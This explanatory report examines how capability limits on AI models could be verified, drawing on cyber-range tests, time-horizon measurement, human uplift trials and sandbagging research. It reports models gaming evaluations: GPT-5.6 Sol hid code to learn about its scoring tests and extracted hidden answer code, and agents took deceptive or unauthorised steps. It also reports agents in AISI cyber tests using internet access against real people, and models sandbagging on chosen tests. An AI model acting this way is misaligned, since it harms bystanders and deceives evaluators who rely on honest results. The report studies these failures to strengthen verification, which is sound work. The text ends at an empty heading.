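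Outside evaluators often have to rush. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. Evaluators under time pressure can easily skimp on elicitation, because a poorly elicited model still produces a score, just a lower one. If an agreement let the inspected party set the timetable, that party could lower its model's score by allowing too little time for testing.

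### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p. If its attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on p at the value that gives such a run a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. At 95 per cent confidence, the success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent after ten straight failures and 3 per cent after a hundred.

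Even a low success rate can be dangerous when a user can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testers therefore need many more attempts than the user they are worried about. To show that someone with 20 tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of any success, they must show that the success rate per try is below about 0.26 per cent, which takes about 1,170 failures in a row. If they make only 20 attempts and all of them fail, the result is still compatible with a 95 per cent chance that the user succeeds at least once.

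These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. When outcomes depend this much on the task, repeated runs of the same task add little information. A hundred failures might come from ten tries at each of ten tasks. If the model always solves a given task or never does, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the bound rises from 3 per cent back to 26.

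The same clustering also affects the attacker's chances. A 5 per cent success rate may mean that an attack always works on one target in 20 and never on the others. Twenty attempts on a single resistant target would then all fail, but an attacker who doesn't care which target is hit could try all 20 and be sure of succeeding once.

The attempts also have to represent what a determined user would try. The runs in a test usually share one harness and one budget, so a missing tool can make a thousand runs fail together. The formula would then give a very low bound, even though the model needed only that tool to succeed. The bound would be just as meaningless if the model underperformed on purpose.

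### Three simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability partly by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that on average Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

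A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

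Suppose an agreement had banned any model that could complete one of these ranges. The findings would have been as follows.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs completed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No breach found |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Breach |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Breach |
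| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | No breach found |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Breach |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No breach found |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Breach |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Breach |

Opus 4.6 would have passed a pass-or-fail limit after ten failed runs, though ten failures are consistent with a true completion rate of up to 26 per cent. Its average of 16 steps was a warning, but it would not have counted under such a limit. Small gains in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, which they aren't, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 per cent of the time would finish 3 runs in 10, and one that succeeded 98.4 per cent of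 the time would finish 6. An agreement meant to give notice of a breach would do better to set an alarm at some number of completed steps well short of the takeover.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. An inspector who certified in April that "Mythos Preview" could not complete the range would have been wrong by May. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some people thought Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks because they had seen results for an early internal version with the same name, which was much weaker than the one selected partners received in April. A finding of compliance therefore has to identify the exact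 checkpoint and lapse when the developer trains it further.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Three completions in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and six are consistent with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. This imprecision hardly matters if one completion is enough to break the limit, but it would matter a lot if the agreement allowed, say, a 20 per cent success rate.

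### The price of an attempt

AISI stopped each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that cap, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. A model's failure therefore showed only that it could not complete the range with 100 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, and many criminals could spend far more.

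A smaller budget might have hidden the ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the same price. If AISI had capped each run at 10 million tokens, it would probably have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes.

At $168 a run, a test large enough to protect against a user with 20 tries would need 1,170 failures and cost around $200,000. A government could easily pay that once, but it would have to pay again for each new checkpoint and each promising harness. An agreement could require the inspected developer to supply the computing power, so that the result would at least not depend on the cost of testing.

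AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the next generation of models solved it every time. If an agreement had tied its limit to this range, the parties would have had almost no warning before a model crossed it.

### What a completed range proves

Even a success proves only that the model can do the task as the test set it up. In AISI's simulation, a configuration error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, though they still had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.

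A developer in a dispute would cite all of this. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber refers to "many well-protected systems", whereas Zero Energy is one small network without defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, although he called it a significant step up. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Parties to an agreement would have to settle such details before the test, because afterwards each would know which interpretation favoured it.

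AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, as a capability test requires. An inspector therefore needs a version of the model that ordinary customers never receive and only the developer can supply.

### Harnesses and test conditions

The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, both from ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. Whether the model exceeded a limit of 90 per cent would therefore have depended on which harness was used.

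The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. For a limit on automated research, the higher score is the relevant one, because a developer can use its own software. Inspectors would therefore need access to the developer's best harness, which the developer may regard as a trade secret.

Changing the harness doesn't always have such a large effect. METR (2026) compared the harness it had used since 2023 with a replacement built by AISI, running five models on the same tasks in both. With the replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 122 minutes to 164, OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78, and Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed. Most of these differences could have been chance. O3 and the older GPT-4o, though, did slightly better in the old harness, for reasons METR couldn't identify. Evaluators can't tell in advance which models will be sensitive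 to the harness, so they have to try several harnesses.

Safety precautions can also weaken a test. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went far beyond their task and used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. The Zero Energy runs were done with the internet off. A real attacker could look up documentation or download tools, so a model that fails without internet access might succeed with it. Scores from before and after the change also need to be compared carefully.

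### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR summarises results from many tasks in a single figure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run on its own. METR fits a curve to the results that can be written as P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P(t) is the probability of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

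A model's time horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. If β were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes. A treaty that banned models with time horizons above 16 hours would therefore have to specify the percentage. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs far less than 50 per cent reliability. A company that wanted to hand over its research to a model without checking the results would need closer to 99 per cent.

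A time horizon is also specific to the kind of task measured. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Long tasks are scarce because people have to spend days on them to establish how hard they are. METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set, but errors in the human times affect shorter horizons too. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting these errors might reduce the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent.

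A fixed limit would be hard to apply to such figures. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729. A limit of four hours, or 240 minutes, lies inside that interval, so the test could not show whether the model complied. The switch to the new tasks and software also raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. If an agreement had set a three-hour limit on this measure, GPT-5 would have gone from under the limit to over it because the evaluators had improved their test.

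### Cheating on the test

Scoring became a serious problem when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

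| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If the limit were 40 hours, about a working week, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure would put the model below the limit, and the other two methods would put it above.

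METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That argument is sound among parties who trust one another, but under an agreement, the finding would depend partly on numbers from the company under inspection once the independent test broke down.

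Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol have also cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish them or appear to. Long tasks matter most for a limit on advanced ability, so an inspector can't accept a pass on them without reading what the model did.

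When a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in a test, the best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again, but outside evaluators may not have time. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If the limit being checked is on hacking, some of the cheating is itself evidence of the ability, because finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is a form of hacking.

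### Faulty and saturated tests

Tests also contain mistakes. When METR revised its task set in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. A scorer that rejects correct answers makes a capable model look safe. Tests can also be too easy. When the best models solve nearly every task, which is known as saturation, the score can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could still calculate time horizons only because it capped each task at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. The cap makes sense for tracking progress from year to year, but an inspector who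 used those scores to clear a model would be relying on a deliberately weakened test. Once even the hard tasks are saturated, developers have to rely on expert judgement.

### Work that a computer can't score

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents its new results. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

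The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics problems, and evaluators prefer the same kind of problem because it is easy to score. Test results may therefore overstate how well models can do the rest of a researcher's job.

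The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is already wide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the models handle much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's internal figure at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any employee's work. It is weaker evidence about the most a model can do, because employees use AI to get their work done and don't search for the best harness or repeat a task twenty times.

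Naam's objection matters little for a limit on hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. It is much more serious for a limit on automated research. A model could score above any plausible time-horizon limit and still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment. Its score would then count as a breach even though the model could not automate research. Inspectors could add open-ended tasks, as METR has, but people have to score them, so rival governments would have to agree on the judges as well as the test.

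## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

Some limits concern what people can do with a model's help, and inspectors can't check those by testing the model alone. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, covers the help a model gives to people with basic technical backgrounds. A model may do very well on a virology exam and still be little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. It may also help the novice but make little difference, if they could have learned the same things from a search engine. To measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

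To measure how much a model helps people, researchers usually run a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a control group without it, so on average the two groups (or "arms") should differ only in their access to the model. If a share p₁ of people succeed with the model and p₀ succeed without it, the uplift can be expressed as the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀. Raising the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples it but adds only two successes per 1,000 attempts, while raising it from 20 to 40 per cent only doubles it but adds 200. An agreement that limits uplift would have to specify which of the two measures it uses.

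It would also need a fixed baseline. Suppose each new model makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did. Every release would pass a twofold limit measured against its predecessor, but after four releases people would be 3.8 times as likely to succeed as they were before the first. Anthropic's notes on CB-2 avoid this problem by using the AI models of 2023 as the fixed comparison.

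### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dual-use work in a real laboratory. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. The organisers used harmless materials and gave participants goals but no instructions.

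One arm of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

That main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no significant difference.

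Other measures favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the model arm succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it carries less weight than the registered one, but it uses far more of the data.

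### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. About 75 people in each arm would have given the trial 90 per cent power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and power fell sharply because so few people in either arm completed them.

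If the models had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the researchers would have expected about five completions in the internet arm and ten in the model arm. But with five in the internet arm, the model arm needed at least 13 for the difference to be significant under the registered test. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling only about 28 per cent of the time. The exact figure depends on the method of calculation. Hong and colleagues give 36 per cent for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, and 73 per cent for a tripling.

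A verifier therefore can't conclude from "no significant difference" that the models gave no uplift, or even that the uplift was less than twofold. The confidence interval is more informative. If an agreement had banned models that triple novices' success rate, this trial would have supported a finding of compliance, because the whole interval lies below 3. If the limit had been a doubling, the trial would have been inconclusive. Both results would apply only to novices like these, working for eight weeks with the models of mid-2025.

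Scientific convention mainly guards against claiming an effect that isn't there. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. This is sensible for a scientist announcing a discovery, but it would have cut the laboratory trial's chance of detecting a doubling to below one in ten. If an agreement treated the absence of a significant difference as compliance, a developer could improve its chances of passing by running a small trial.

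A better rule would require the whole interval to lie below the limit, so a small trial would count against the developer. Trials would then be expensive even for a developer that had kept to the limit. If a model gave no help and the base rate stayed at 6.6 per cent, the developer would need about 460 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the uplift was less than twofold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, already recommends that developers explain what an uplift study does and doesn't have the power to detect.

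### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation for the result is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and that text conveys poorly. Consistent with this, participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report another cause, which they and colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND found in the participants' chats and notebooks.

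The task began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model arm as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 41 per cent of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had gone wrong at the planning stage, where the models often gave bad advice.

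Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. They expect that later trials could find more uplift. If they are right, the 2025 result can't support a claim that today's models are safe, because some of the protection against misuse came from a weakness that developers have since removed.

Novices also get less out of a model than it can deliver. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured novices on written and computer-based work, with one group of 10 people and another of 47. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores on one of its tests, a set of troubleshooting questions in virology. Novices with models averaged 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for leading experts who took portions of the test, but the latest models working alone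 scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices' score is the relevant one for a limit on uplift, while the models' own scores are relevant to a limit on model ability. The gap may narrow as people get better at using the model, even if the model doesn't change.

### Trials that grade written plans

Anthropic ran a much smaller trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 contractors who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no comparable trial by any of the six other developers it reviewed.

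Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that participants with Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than those with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which it described as a precaution. It had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. It later said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons.

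The trial had only nine people in each group, but graders can score a plan on a scale, which yields more information per person than a pass or a fail. A trial of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top eighth. It can therefore reliably detect only large effects, and Anthropic apparently found one. The trial can't show whether a better plan leads to a working weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned the evaluations behind the decision on these grounds. The laboratory trial gives their doubt some support, since many of its participants had plausible advice that didn't work.

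Amazon tried to make such trials more rigorous by defining its terms in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specified who counted as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan had to cover, and the minimum number of casualties in a scenario (100). For the chemical scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in it. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan then judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

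Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, and others wrote one with only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although some plans from the other fields also contained instructions that the graders rated as equal to an expert's. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having more time.

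### Persuasion

Large trials are much easier to run when the harmful ability has a harmless equivalent that takes a few minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of them at AISI or the University of Oxford, ran four registered experiments with 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Members of the public talked to either an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, then rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale.

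The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

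The study also produced an informative null result. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. A verifier could use this result to rule out an advantage of more than about 2 points under those conditions. The laboratory trial also found no significant difference, but its interval was too wide to rule out a doubling.

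Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, rather than people who have AI with people who lack it. Their results therefore apply directly to a limit defined by expert human performance. They apply to uplift only if a campaigner would let the model conduct the whole conversation, which is quite realistic in text. The results also depend on when persuasion is measured. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The same model could therefore exceed a limit on immediate persuasion but stay within a limit on lasting persuasion.

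### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR used the same method to study software development, which is relevant to limits on automated research. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

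METR suspected the slowdown might not last, and considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson. This matters for a threshold like Anthropic's, because staff who report that AI has made them many times as productive could have become less productive.

The slowdown has probably ended. In a follow-up with tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who had taken part before (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for new recruits (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most had dropped out of the experiment. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers now refuse to work without AI, which the trial requires for its control group.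 METR also found that many developers run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measures their output well.

Voluntary trials of working researchers become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because participants can withhold the tasks on which it would help most. The trials then underestimate the uplift, so an agreement that relied on them could miss a large acceleration. Trials that give novices assigned tasks have less of this problem.

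### Delay, participants and cost

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025 and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. Developers released two new models during the trial, and the researchers let participants switch to them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, which would give a clearer result, but the model may be out of date by publication. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months, and notes that even a new user interface could change the result. An agreement that required a trial before each release would delay releases by months. If it allowed release first, people could misuse a model before anyone had measured its uplift. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 suggests a workable compromise: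 apply the stricter rules until a developer has evidence that they aren't needed.

The participants in these trials also differ from the people a limit is meant to stop. They are often students, who tend to be motivated and used to AI, but they don't want to cause harm and they stop when the study ends. A real attacker might spend a year on the project or learn to use the model far better than someone with four hours of training. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants given the model never uploaded an image for it to examine. One unusually able and determined person might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, and an average over 77 people is a poor guide to what someone that rare could do.

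Ethics and law require a safe substitute for the dangerous task, and each substitute leaves something out. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and it split the work into separate tasks. These simplifications make success easier for both groups, so they could raise or lower the measured ratio between their results. Trials of written plans cover more stages, but experts have to guess whether a plan would succeed.

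Control groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI. Search engines now include AI answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants may use commercial models after hours. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

The cost depends mostly on how long the task takes. The persuasion experiments took roughly 4,400 hours of conversation, whereas the laboratory trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' work. A version of the laboratory trial with 460 people in each arm would take about 136,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $2.7 million in wages alone, for a single set of models. A trial also needs funders who don't control the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped to fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory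 board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Rival governments would probably want the funders to be less involved.

### The case for running them anyway

Despite these problems, trials with people provide the most direct evidence about harm available before it occurs. Benchmarks had suggested that models already outperformed virologists, and only the laboratory trial showed how little that ability helped novices in the laboratory in 2025. A trial can also reveal uses of a model that evaluators would not have thought to test. If it finds a large uplift, a developer can hardly dismiss the result as an artefact of multiple-choice questions.

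Trials are too slow and expensive for inspectors to run on every model, but they can make quicker tests more meaningful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* discusses using a few large studies of real uplift to derive benchmarks that evaluators can run at scale. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues identified a planning step at which bad advice from the models had stopped many participants, and evaluators can test a new model on that step in an afternoon. If the new model gets it right, the old trial no longer supports a claim of compliance, and inspectors have a reason to pay for another one.

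## Models that hide ability or recognise a test

The tests and trials described so far can all understate what a model can do. The evaluator may have elicited the ability badly, with a poor harness or too few tokens. The developer may have arranged a low score to avoid triggering a limit. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares such a developer with Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Or the model may underperform on its own, without anyone having intended it. Researchers call it sandbagging when the developer or the model causes the underperformance deliberately.

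An inspector sees the same low score whether the inspector failed to draw out the model's full ability, the developer rigged the result, or the model held back by itself. The parties to an agreement would want to respond differently to each. The first is the inspector's mistake and the second is a breach, while in the third the model may have misled its developer as well as the inspector.

### Building a model with a known secret

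Researchers can't measure how well a method finds hidden abilities unless they already know what is hidden. They therefore build "model organisms", models trained to have a particular trait so that others can study it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The good answers given with the password show that the ability exists, and testers who don't know the password try to bring it out by other means. If the model scores S₀ without the password, Sₚ with it and Sₜ after the testers' attempts, they have recovered (Sₜ − S₀)/(Sₚ − S₀) of the hidden performance.

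Further training recovered much of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

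They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to identify good answers and reward them. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to reward. An inspector could face the same problem with a model that always fails.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues formally defined sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) summarises their main result, that developers can instruct or train current models to underperform on chosen tests while keeping their general performance the same. In a later experiment, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), researchers told models to hit a target score on a general-knowledge test. Models that reasoned better and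 followed instructions more closely were more prone to sandbagging, so the problem may grow as models improve.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), used locks that were harder to remove than a simple password. Tice and colleagues report that further training still worked against these locks. But like Greenblatt's experiments, *The Elicitation Game* was mainly about recovering abilities that the researchers had hidden themselves. An inspector also needs to know how often a method would flag a model that is hiding nothing.

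### Adding noise

Tice and colleagues proposed a method that needs no demonstrations. They make small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and test it again. This noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before it badly damages the ability, so the score goes up. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it.

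For honest models, the best noisy version beat the original by an average of at most 14 per cent, and usually by much less. For models that had been told to fail or had a password lock, the gain ranged from 18 per cent to a factor of ten. A simple classifier that used the ratio of the best noisy version's performance to the original's was right about 96 per cent of the time on models it had not seen.

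Even this accuracy could lead to many false accusations if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in a hundred sandbags, and the classifier misjudges 4 per cent of sandbagging models and 4 per cent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 96 and wrongly flag 396, so about four in five accusations would be false.

The method is also expensive for long tasks. One search tests about 500 altered versions of the model, made by adding five random patterns of noise at about a hundred strengths each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's Zero Energy range was $168 a run, and at that price one attempt with each version would cost about $84,000. Most of the original experiments used multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues warn that noise may damage more demanding abilities too quickly for the method to work.

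### A contest between trainers and testers

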